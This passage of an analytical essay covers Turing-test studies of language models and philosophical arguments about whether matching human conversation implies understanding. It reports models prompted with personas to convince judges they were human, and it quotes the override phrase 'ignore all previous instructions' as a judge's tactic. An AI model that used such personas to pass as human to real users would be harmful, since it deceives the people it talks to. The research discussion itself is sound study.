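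They tested three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, along with ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They gave each language model a basic prompt with instructions to convince the judge it was human in the Turing test it was about to take. The prompt also contained the human players' instructions and some recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa received a *persona prompt*, which added instructions to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

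The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge chose it as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

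ELIZA served as a check on the judges. If they had been guessing, ELIZA would have won about half its games too. Its low score shows that they could spot a poor imitation, though some chose it as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

Turing's 1950 standard was that judges should be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 meets it even without a persona, since judges were right in 64 per cent of its games. The undergraduate judges, however, were right in 72 per cent, so it did not meet the standard with them.

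### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games, for example about the other party's job or day. In half of games, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, although Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic.

Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective for telling models from people. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can answer them easily because people have written so much about things like being in love. Judges were most often right when they typed nonsense, said something strange, or tried a *jailbreak*, a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". We would expect this if models do worst on conversation histories that rarely appear in human text. But few judges tried these tactics,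 and those who did may have been better at spotting models anyway.

Judges mostly cited the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation as reasons for their verdicts. Their verdicts were more accurate when they cited something the witness didn't know. A language model can answer far more questions than most people can, so to pass as a person it has to withhold some of the answers it could give.

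The undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions than the Prolific workers, but they also did better with almost every other kind of question. They may have benefited from talking to fellow students, whom they could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. Neither knowing about language models nor frequently using chatbots reliably made people better judges.

### Fifteen minutes

Jones and Bergen ran a further test with fifteen-minute games instead of five-minute ones. In it, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, and the typical conversation grew to 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa won 56 per cent, while ELIZA won 17 per cent.

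An ideal judge gains evidence with every token, so longer conversations should have made the machines easier to identify. LLaMa's win rate among Prolific workers fell from 65 per cent to 56 per cent in the fifteen-minute test, but each test had only about 150 games, so chance alone could explain the drop. Within the fifteen-minute test, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Either the extra messages contained little evidence or the judges couldn't use it.

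### A test in Finnish

All these games were in English, which dominates the text that models learn from. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because models are trained on much less Finnish text and Finns speak quite differently from how they write. An earlier test among rock climbers had also suggested that models have trouble passing as members of some groups. The model in that test could use climbers' slang and give facts about the sport, but it couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

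Segersven and Henttonen ran their test in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. They asked the model to write its own prompt, so that its success would depend less on their prompting skill. The prompt was to act as a Finn aged between 18 and 35, leave some sentences unfinished, forget details, and avoid lists and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

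Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The judges did no better than chance, and the model passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance.

There were too few games, though, to distinguish clear failure from clear success. Among judges who reached a verdict, the true rate of correct verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 67 per cent. If Finnish judges can spot the machine 65 per cent of the time, a test of this size would fail to detect that ability more often than not. The machine passed if judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, a standard that is easier to meet in a smaller test.

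The judges' explanations are more informative than their score. They gave a verdict after each question and at the end, and in 23 of these verdicts they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Only two were right, while 15 were wrong and six were undecided. The model was usually the one using slang, so treating slang as a sign of the machine would have given the right answer in 15 of the 17 decided cases. Judges did better when they used their knowledge of what language models can and can't do. An overall score near chance can therefore hide real differences between the human's replies and the machine's, if some judges interpret those differences correctly and others draw the opposite conclusion.

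### Winning too often

A machine whose replies had exactly the same distribution as human replies would win half its three-party games on average, but GPT-4.5 with a persona won 185 out of 254. Chance alone would almost never produce a result so far from half, so the model's replies must have differed from those of the human witnesses in some way that the judges could detect. The judges mistook that difference for a sign of being human.

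A judge who reversed these verdicts would have been right 73 per cent of the time, which sets a minimum for the distance between the two distributions. Reading two transcripts can at most double a judge's advantage over guessing, so given the right questions, the best judge of a single transcript must be right at least 61 per cent of the time. The total variation distance is then at least 0.23, and it may be much larger, since these judges had no training and no feedback on their verdicts.

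Jones and Bergen, like Mahoney, explain that a machine can win by fitting the judge's idea of a human better than the human does. They add that judges also expect an AI to talk a certain way, so a machine can gain by talking differently. This would explain why ELIZA sometimes won by being rude and why GPT-4.5 succeeded with slang.

They also consider the objection that a machine which wins too often has failed a test of indistinguishability. They answer that people also differ in how human they seem. If two students played against each other, judges might pick the funnier one as the human in most games. GPT-4.5 might therefore reply exactly as an unusually convincing person would and still win 73 per cent of the time. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done just as well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This is a fair answer if the aim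 is to pass as some person, but the indistinguishability argument concerns a machine that talks like a random member of the population, which GPT-4.5 did not do.

A win rate of about 50 per cent doesn't prove that a machine matches humans, because it can average out large differences between judges. LLaMa's 56 per cent combines 45 per cent among undergraduates with 65 per cent among Prolific workers, and the Prolific result is too far from 50 per cent to be plausibly due to chance. A machine could even score exactly 50 per cent if half the judges always identified it and the other half always took it for the human.

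### Readers and classifiers

A judge need not take part in the conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected 72,191 judgements from 1,916 people and ten computer programs on whether people or machines had done various tasks, from captioning images to holding a conversation. An earlier version of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, describes the conversation task. Pairs of speakers exchanged up to 24 messages on topics such as sports and films, and other people then read the conversations and judged who had written them.

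The readers called people human 66 per cent of the time and machines human 53 per cent of the time. They were therefore right about 57 per cent of the time on average, somewhat better than guessing. Longer conversations helped them only slightly. A group of 33 AI experts was better at recognising machines but no better at recognising people.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into human and machine. It was right about 66 per cent of the time, even though it was given only one sentence at a time and the human readers saw whole conversations. Its results differed most clearly from the readers' judgements on BlenderBot, an older chatbot. In conversations between two machines, readers called BlenderBot human 67 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they did for conversations between two people. Yet BlenderBot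 was the easiest model for the classifier to detect.

Much of the classifier's advantage over people came from training. When it was trained on only as many examples as people got in a practice session, it did about as well as they did. It did slightly worse on output from models that weren't in its training data, so it had mainly learned patterns specific to particular models. The evidence against a match still stands, because a model that reproduced the human distribution would have no such patterns to learn.

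The same researchers ran a live version in which judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges were right every time. Unlike the readers, they could choose their own questions. They could also recognize the model because it sometimes refused to answer and said that it was an AI, and because its timing and message length still differed from those of people typing on phones. When the researchers switched to a version of Llama 3 70B without safeguards, the judges made some mistakes, but fewer as the conversations got longer. The perfect score therefore came at least partly from GPT-3.5-Turbo's training to act as an assistant. Most of the models in this study are several years old, so its scores are a poor guide to current systems.

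Classifiers have also done well at telling model-written text from human text on social media, which people find difficult. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people pairs of discussions, each with a real one from Reddit and one that a language model had written on the same topic. People picked the real one 66 per cent of the time when GPT-4o had written the fake, but only 56 per cent when Llama 3 70B had. The best judges relied mostly on style, noticing that the models were too polite and formal, and rarely sarcastic.

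Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, gave a similar task to a classifier. They asked nine models to write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. When the prompt included a persona description of the user, the usual method at the time, the classifier correctly told AI replies from human ones at least 85 per cent of the time for every model on every site. Replies on X were the hardest to tell apart.

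These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Bouleimen's readers. The readers were untrained and compared whole discussions side by side, while the classifier was trained on many labelled examples and was given single replies. The models and prompts also differed. Still, the classifier's results alone show that these models were far from a match. An accuracy of 85 per cent means that the total variation distance is at least 0.7 for a single sentence.

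Weaker evidence suggests that machine dialogue also differs in its choice of topics. *Semantic Delta* (Scantamburlo, Mezzanzana and colleagues, 2026) used a program that scores a text on about 200 themes according to its vocabulary, then subtracted the second-highest score from the highest. A dialogue that keeps to one subject therefore gets a high result. The average for three small OpenAI models was more than twice that for human text, though both averages were small. But the human text came from *Friends* scripts, Shakespeare's plays and Reddit threads about ChatGPT. Some of the prompts also told the models to discuss a particular subject, and two people given the same instructions might have kept to it too.

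### Base models and chat-tuned models

Pagan and colleagues found that base models were harder to tell apart from humans than chat-tuned ones. Base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus did best under the usual method. With the best settings for each model, a classifier's accuracy was mostly between 75 and 85 per cent on base models, and higher on chat-tuned ones. Llama with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) was no more human-like than models about a tenth of its size.

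One would expect this direction, since chat tuning favours text that raters like. Raters tend to reward politeness, and people on social media are often rude. Toxicity, a measure of how insulting a text is, was among the features that best separated the models' replies from human ones. Expressions of positive emotion also differed.

Pagan and colleagues tried several ways to make the replies more human-like:

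| Change | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Describe the user's interests and style | Almost none, or a slight rise |
| Add ten of the user's own replies | Falls by 2 to 6 points |
| Add the user's earlier posts on related subjects | Falls by 2 to 10 points |
| Train the model further on replies from the site | Varies, and often rises for base models |
| Generate 20 replies and keep the most human-looking | Usually falls by 5 to 10 points |

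A predictor infers who is speaking from the text it is given, so it makes sense that real examples helped more than a description. Ten replies show how a person punctuates, jokes and insults people, and a summary leaves most of that out. But no combination of changes reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

Even an accuracy of 75 per cent implies a large error. The total variation distance is at least 0.5, so by Pinsker's inequality the KL divergence is at least 0.5 nats for the reply. For a 25-token reply, that averages at least 0.02 nats of excess loss per token, which is at least 200 times the 0.0001 nats per token that would keep an ideal judge close to guessing over 500 tokens.

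Pagan and colleagues also measured how close each machine reply was in meaning to the user's actual reply. When they chose the most human-looking of 20 replies, the similarity fell. When they chose the most similar reply, it was often still easy to detect as machine-written. They call this a trade-off between sounding human and saying what a human would say.

The similarity score is a poor measure of the second quality, however, because it compares the machine's reply with the single reply the user gave. A perfect imitator can therefore score lower than a bad one. In the earlier example, three guests in four ask for coffee. A program that always says "coffee" matches the guest's answer 75 per cent of the time, while a program with exactly the right probabilities matches it only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), because it sometimes says "tea" when the guest wanted coffee.

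### Weak tests of pure prediction

None of the Turing tests with human judges measured how well next-token prediction alone can match people. GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 are chat-tuned, and Jones and Bergen used the chat-tuned version of LLaMa. Without a persona, these models talk like assistants because their developers trained them to, so GPT-4.5's win rate of 36 per cent without one is poor evidence that next-token prediction alone can't match people.

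GPT-4.5's win rate of 73 per cent with a persona is equally poor evidence that a next-token predictor can match human conversation. Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt after testing five prompts on seven models to see which worked best. That is a reasonable way to find out whether a machine can win, but it selects for whatever convinces judges, whether or not real people talk that way. The prompt also made GPT-4.5 play the same kind of young person in every game, while the Prolific workers it competed against averaged 39 years old. A machine that matched those workers would have played a middle-aged person much of the time.

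The basic prompt gave the models the goal of seeming human, but they didn't work out how to do it on their own. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that they can appear human-like but have "maybe not as much the ability to figure out what it would take". Given the opening of a chat between two strangers, a perfect predictor would continue as one of them without needing to figure out how to seem human.

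A persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate with human judges, but adding a persona description made almost no difference with Pagan and colleagues' classifier. The prompts and tasks were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, we would expect these results if a persona brought a machine's replies closer to the judge's idea of a human without bringing them much closer to what people write.

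Pagan and colleagues' base models come closest to a test of pure prediction, but their set-up also departed from it in three ways. The prompts asked for a reply in a certain style, whereas a base model is trained to continue text. The models lacked some of the context that the users had when they wrote their replies. Finally, the researchers used a *temperature* of 0.8, a setting that adjusts a model's probabilities before it draws each token. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.8, the program raises each one to the power 1/0.8 and rescales them to add up to one, which makes likely tokens likelier. If a perfect predictor of the guests' drinks ran at this setting, its share of "tea" would fall from 25 per cent to 20. The classifier could then detect an error caused by the setting rather than the predictor.

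A more direct test would be to give a base model the opening of a real conversation between strangers and let it continue at a temperature of 1. Jones and Bergen have published the transcripts of all their games, so researchers could use the human witnesses' replies for comparison. They could not calculate the model's excess loss from its log loss on those replies, but they could train a classifier to tell the model's replies from the witnesses'. The classifier's accuracy on new games would give a lower bound on how much the two distributions differ.

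## Could a machine match human conversation and understand nothing?

No system tested so far matches human conversation exactly, but suppose a future one does. The natural reason to say it understands is that it answers any question as sensibly as a person would, and we have little better evidence that other people understand. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that such behaviour is not enough. He described a machine that could reply sensibly to anything a judge might type, but worked so simply that hardly anyone would say it could think.

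### Defining intelligence by behaviour

Block wanted to refute the view that intelligence is purely a matter of behaviour, so he began by looking for its best version. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He improved the definition in stages:

1. A machine is intelligent if it passes the Turing test. This treats the test as infallible, although a machine could pass by luck.
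2. A machine is intelligent if it has a disposition to pass. This still depends on the judges, who may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a mindless one. The secretary of ELIZA's inventor asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.
3. A machine is intelligent if it has a disposition to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". This removes the judge and covers questions that nobody happens to ask.
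4. A machine is intelligent if it has the *capacity* to reply sensibly in this way. People who are paralysed or playing dumb have no disposition to give sensible replies, but they still have the capacity.

Block doubted that anyone could define "sensible" without already assuming what intelligence is, but he let his opponents have the word.

The usual objections to behaviourism don't apply to the last definition. A good actor can show every sign of pain without feeling any, so pain behaviour doesn't prove pain. Perfectly faking the ability to hold an intelligent conversation is much harder to imagine, but Block's machine is meant to do it.

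### The lookup-table machine

The machine works as follows:

1. Take every series of sentences that people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because a keyboard has finitely many keys and the time is limited.
2. Keep only those that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. A vast team of programmers could in principle select them, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
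3. Record these conversations on tape.
4. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
5. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

A smaller version stores a tree of conversations, with one reply to each remark the judge could make at each point. Both versions can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so they satisfy the definition. Yet Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that exact point in the conversation.

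The idea is older than Block's paper. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber traces it to 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy remarked that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would meet Turing's standard without thinking in the usual sense.

Block concludes from this example that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view he calls *psychologism*. On this view, two systems could behave identically whatever anyone might say to them, yet one could be intelligent and the other not at all.

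Psychologism does not require a machine to think as humans do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work on quite different principles. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies doesn't count as intelligence.

### A table that predicts perfectly

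Block admitted that he hadn't shown that his machine could duplicate a real person's replies. A small change to the tape would make this possible. In the earlier example, 35 per cent of people answer "Did you sleep well?" with "Not really." Suppose the tape holds 4,000 conversations that begin with this question, and 1,400 of them continue with that answer. A machine that picks one of these conversations at random then gives that answer 35 per cent of the time. It is carrying out Mahoney's division, P(qa) / P(q), by counting recordings.

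The tape must also cover questions that nobody has ever asked, with replies in the proportions that people would give. How often each question appears doesn't matter, because only the proportions among its replies affect what the machine says.

The finite table that makes human replies computable can hold the same information. It has a row of next-token probabilities for every possible transcript. The machine finds the row for the current transcript, draws a token, and moves to the row for the longer transcript. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table needs 10²⁵⁰⁰ rows just for transcripts of 500 tokens.

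This table is a perfect predictor, even after the conversation histories a hostile judge might create. Block can therefore accept the indistinguishability argument and its conclusion that a predictor could match human conversation, and still deny that the predictor would understand anything.

### What is wrong with the table?

Block argues that he hasn't given "intelligent" a new meaning, because our ordinary idea of intelligence already allows for misleading performances. In his example, a man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Anyone who found this out would stop taking Jones's brilliant play as a sign of intelligence.

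The table's replies are borrowed too, but Block says the machine would be just as stupid if the same table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. He thinks its basic problem is that it lacks "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving. He admits he can't say much more, but argues that he doesn't need to. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

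The argument therefore depends on the judgement that finding a recording and printing the next line isn't thinking. If we accept that judgement, Block has shown that sensible behaviour does not logically guarantee understanding, however long or varied the conversation. His machine only has to be logically possible. Posting in an online forum as NedBlock (2010), he agreed that nobody could ever build it and said that his point was "a conceptual one". This leaves open whether a machine that people could build might pass without understanding.

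### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle used a different example to reach a much broader conclusion. His immediate target was a program from Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

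Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, identifying each symbol only by its shape. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands out are answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since a computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

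Block's machine retrieves replies that someone has already written, whereas the man in the room runs a program that computes each reply. That program can be as complicated as we like, so it could be a next-token predictor. The man would do the arithmetic on paper to get the probabilities, then roll dice to choose each token. If the predictor were perfect, he would match a Chinese speaker exactly.

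The two arguments also differ in how many machines they exclude. Block objects to one very simple kind of processing and thinks that some symbol-manipulating machines are intelligent. Searle denies that running a program is ever enough by itself for understanding.

Many researchers gave Searle what he called the *systems reply*, which says that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

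Some defenders say the man then contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replied that they are nothing alike. The English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to think the Chinese one understands is that it passes the Turing test, and the original question was whether passing is enough to show understanding.

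Searle is right that the systems reply needs some support besides the good answers. But his argument has a gap, because a whole can have abilities that its parts lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a counterexample by the philosopher David Cole, who imagined that each of his neurons was conscious. Even if the neurons thought only in Chinese, together they could produce a person who understood English. Likewise, the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't rule out that his calculations produce something that does. Memorising the rules removes the room and the paper, but the man might still be different from whatever his calculations produce.

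The Chinese room therefore doesn't settle whether a program could understand. Searle's deeper reason for thinking it couldn't is that rules about the shapes of symbols can't give the symbols meaning. This raises the question of how words get their meaning.

### Passing as statistical evidence

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, but he thinks a Turing test can provide overwhelming evidence that a machine isn't of that kind. He compares the test to an *interactive proof*, a method from computer science in which a sceptic questions someone who claims to know something. Correct answers could be lucky guesses, but the chance of that shrinks rapidly as the questions continue.

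Suppose Peter claims to know that two large networks of points and lines have different structures. Victoria secretly picks one, scrambles the positions of its points, and asks him which one she picked. Peter can tell if the structures differ, but if they are the same, he can only guess, because the scrambled network could have come from either. His chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

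Shieber applies similar reasoning to conversation. Say that a machine has a general capacity to converse if it can respond sensibly to at least half of all possible series of remarks. A judge tries k of them at random, and the machine copes with more than three-quarters. If it lacked the general capacity, the probability of such a good result would be less than

$$e^{-k/16}$$

which is about one in 500 for 100 trials and one in 10²⁷ for 1,000. This rules out a machine that types at random and happens to get lucky.

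It also makes memorising much harder, because a machine that stores its replies needs them for at least half of all possible conversations, not just the few that the judge tries. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so doubling the length of the test squares the number of entries.

This inference depends on how the judge chooses her questions. If she keeps to subjects the machine's makers prepared for, a small store of replies may be enough to answer her. Shieber notes that a transcript therefore proves less to an outsider than to the judge, since only she knows whether someone arranged the questions in advance.

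### Could the table fit in the universe?

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated how long a conversation could last before the table became too big for the universe:

1. English carries about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word. At 200 spoken words a minute, that is 5 × 200 / 60, or about 17 bits a second. After t seconds, there are therefore about 2^(16.7t) things that the judge could plausibly have said, and the table needs an entry for each.
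2. Assume that space can hold one bit in every cube with sides one Planck length long. The Planck length is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, and any attempt to store information on a smaller scale would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole.
3. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old. Shieber takes the part of it that could affect the conversation to be a ball with a radius of half that many light-years, which could hold about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits.
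4. Even with only one bit per entry, the table fits only if 2^(16.7t) is no more than that number:

$$t \le \frac{\log_2(5\times10^{183})}{16.7} \approx \frac{610}{16.7} \approx 37 \text{ seconds}$$

Most of this store would be useless, because no signal travels faster than light. Anything more than 37 light-seconds away couldn't affect a conversation that lasted 37 seconds. The store must therefore be smaller, which shortens the longest possible conversation. A shorter conversation shrinks the usable store again, and the calculation settles at 27 seconds, a limit that doesn't depend on the size or age of the universe.

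Shieber also worked out the limit for other stores:

| Store | Longest conversation (seconds) |
|---|---|
| The whole accessible universe, ignoring signal time | 36.6 |
| The same, if the universe were ten times older | 37.2 |
| Any size, allowing for signal time | 27.1 |
| Any size, with a stricter physical limit based on surface area | 18 |
| A ball the size of the Earth | 25.2 |
| A ball with a radius of one mile | 23.1 |
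| The same ball, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 |

The results barely change with the assumptions because they depend on the logarithm of the store's size. Shieber made an error in converting metres to Planck lengths, which makes his figure for the universe about 18 times too large, but correcting it shortens the conversation by only a quarter of a second. In his 2007 paper, he considered the possibility that an estimate of the universe's capacity was too low by 1,000 orders of magnitude. Even then, the table would run out after about 800 words.

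If the table stores one reply for each point in a conversation, only the judge's words multiply the number of entries. The limits then apply only to the time the judge spends talking, so the whole conversation could last longer. Typing is also slower than speech. The 610 bits in the calculation correspond to about 610 characters, and some judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games may have typed fewer than that. So Shieber's most generous limit doesn't strictly rule out a table for a short typed game.

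However, real computers are far smaller than the universe. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. At one bit per entry, a table of that size could cover only about 43 characters from the judge, the length of "Do you live near here, or are you visiting?"

Shieber concludes that the objection from memorising machines is invalid. He is right if the objection is that a machine that passes a proper test might have memorised its replies. But this doesn't refute Block's conceptual point, which doesn't depend on whether the machine could fit in the universe.

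Shieber's calculation also doesn't prove that a machine that passes the test is intelligent. That conclusion requires the further premise that anything able to reply sensibly without an exponentially large store is intelligent. His six-line program shows why the conditions of the test matter. It talks to two judges at once and passes each one's messages to the other, like Jones with his grandmasters. Both judges have a sensible conversation, but the program contributes nothing to it. Isolating the machine would prevent this trick, though other compact programs may need different answers.

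### A mind turned into a table

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott questions whether the table is as stupid as it looks. He first insists that it must be exhaustive. Block had suggested that a smaller table with some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and confused. McDermott estimates that a complete table for an hour's conversation would need more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries, even after he limits the judge's messages to 500 characters of mostly common words. A few tricks would hardly reduce that number. Anyone who made the program small enough to build would have to solve the real problems of language and reasoning, and the result would no longer be a simple table.

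McDermott then asks where the table's entries come from. If an actor secretly answers the judge's messages as Aunt Bertha, the judge is plainly talking to the actor. If a huge team of actors instead records a reply to every message the judge might send next, and the machine plays back the one that fits, the judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. The team could work two messages ahead, then three, and eventually record the whole conversation tree in advance. McDermott sees no point at which the delay becomes long enough to matter. He therefore disqualifies any table that intelligent beings wrote by acting out the conversations.

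His alternative is to make the table from a computer program that models a human mind. He assumes that such a program is possible and has whatever mental states the person would have, except perhaps conscious experience. The program keeps a store of beliefs, so if the judge says that his name is Pradeep, it can use the name later. We can turn this program into a table in four steps:

1. The program normally waits for a message and then works out a reply. Since the number of possible messages is finite, give it a separate branch for each one.
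2. In each branch, both the message and the program's beliefs are now known. Work out the reply and the new beliefs in advance, and write the reply into the branch.
3. Repeat this for every possible next message, until every branch has used up the hour.
4. Every effect that the name "Pradeep" could have on the conversation is now in some stored reply, so delete the beliefs.

The result is Block's table, a list of instructions for which reply to print after each possible series of messages. Software that makes programs run faster already uses similar steps on a small scale, and none of these steps changes what the program does. McDermott finds no step at which the program would plausibly stop being intelligent, so he concludes that if the original program has mental states, the table has them too.

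He also thinks the table seems stupid partly because we picture a person looking things up in it. That person would need to understand very little, but is only one part of the machine. This argument is close to the systems reply to Searle.

The lack of a clear stopping point doesn't prove that nothing changes. A man can go bald one hair at a time, though no single hair makes the difference. The second step is also open to doubt, because working out the program's reply to a known message requires the same calculations that the program would have done during the conversation. If those calculations are thinking, the thinking takes place while the table is being made, and the table only stores the results. McDermott rejected the actors' table for this reason.

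His argument does show how hard it would be to get the right entries. Apart from an incredible accident, the only known ways to fill the table are to use people or to run something that can already converse as they do. The table may be stupid, but it doesn't show how a machine could converse like a person without a thinker being involved at any stage. He also acknowledges a condition on his argument. If no program can have mental states, then the table can't either, but that conclusion follows from the general claim about programs, and the table adds nothing to it.

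### A searching test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that imaginary machines were a distraction from Turing's proposal. In 1978, responding to an early version of Block's paper, he objected that intelligence requires a way to avoid an exponential explosion of possibilities, which the table obviously lacks. He accepted Block's definition of intelligence with that condition added. In a 1985 essay that Shieber quotes, he called Turing's test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking". On this view, nothing without understanding would actually pass a probing test, even if we can imagine something that would.

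Dennett's claim is about machines that could really exist, so Block's table doesn't refute it. The claim also applies only if the judge asks searching questions. Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk and seldom tested knowledge or reasoning, so GPT-4.5's success is little evidence about whether Dennett was right. A judge could instead ask for a pun, have the machine explain it to a child, and then ask how to fix the joke for a listener who had never heard one of the words. Each question depends on the last answer, so the machine's makers could hardly prepare answers to all of them.

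Block had two replies to Dennett's condition. The first is that adding it means giving up the purely behavioural definition, because the condition concerns how the machine produces its answers. This is correct, but the concession is small, because Shieber's argument suggests that a long enough test can by itself reveal whether a machine meets the condition.

The second is that a machine might avoid the explosion and still not think. Block imagined a computer that works out what your fingers would type by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body. It would need no more equipment to run for a year than for an hour. He thought it would only be calculating particle movements, even while it produced your philosophical arguments. He also imagined a robot that contains a tiny person with a manual of your psychology. When the robot is asked about your favourite philosopher, the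 person works out that you would make the sound "Heraclitus" and makes the robot say it, without understanding the question or the answer.

These examples are much less convincing than the table, and Block only sketched an argument for them. According to Shieber, Block told him in 2002 that his own claim about simulating a person's mental processes went too far. Block dismissed the table because its processing is extremely simple, but a full simulation of a person is at least as complicated as the person. Anyone who denies that the simulation understands needs a different reason, such as Searle's claim that no program is enough for understanding.

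Block's table of all possible conversations is too large to fit on a real computer, so a predictor that does fit must work out most of its replies from something far smaller. It needn't simulate a person to do this. Until we know what it works out its replies from, we can't use Block's argument to decide whether it understands.

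## Can a system that learns only from text learn what words mean?

Searle thought that rules for handling symbols could never give the symbols meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) reach a similar conclusion by considering the training data. They argue that a system trained only to predict text can't learn meaning, because the text doesn't contain it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

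Bender and Koller call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, its *form*. They define *meaning* as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding an expression is working out i from e. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window, which isn't a piece of language. Training text, however much there is, supplies the expressions but not the intents, so a predictor is like someone who has to learn how two columns of a table match while seeing only one.

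### The octopus test

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies very accurately. He then cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

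Small talk goes well because O's messages only need to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building it. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B did to similar messages. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. O can't help, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

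Bender and Koller use the story to make a claim about behaviour as well as meaning. The Chinese room gives perfect answers without understanding, but they say that a system trained only on form would also fail a sensitive enough test. If they are right, no amount of training on text could produce the perfect predictor that the indistinguishability argument requires.

They tried the bear question on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One suggestion was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that this sum was beyond "any pure LM".

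The prediction about arithmetic was wrong. Malach's network, which learned only by next-token prediction, got nearly all its four-digit multiplications right, each of which involves many sums like three plus five. In 2022, Piantadosi and Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* cited language models that could already solve complex quantitative problems and write coherent stories.

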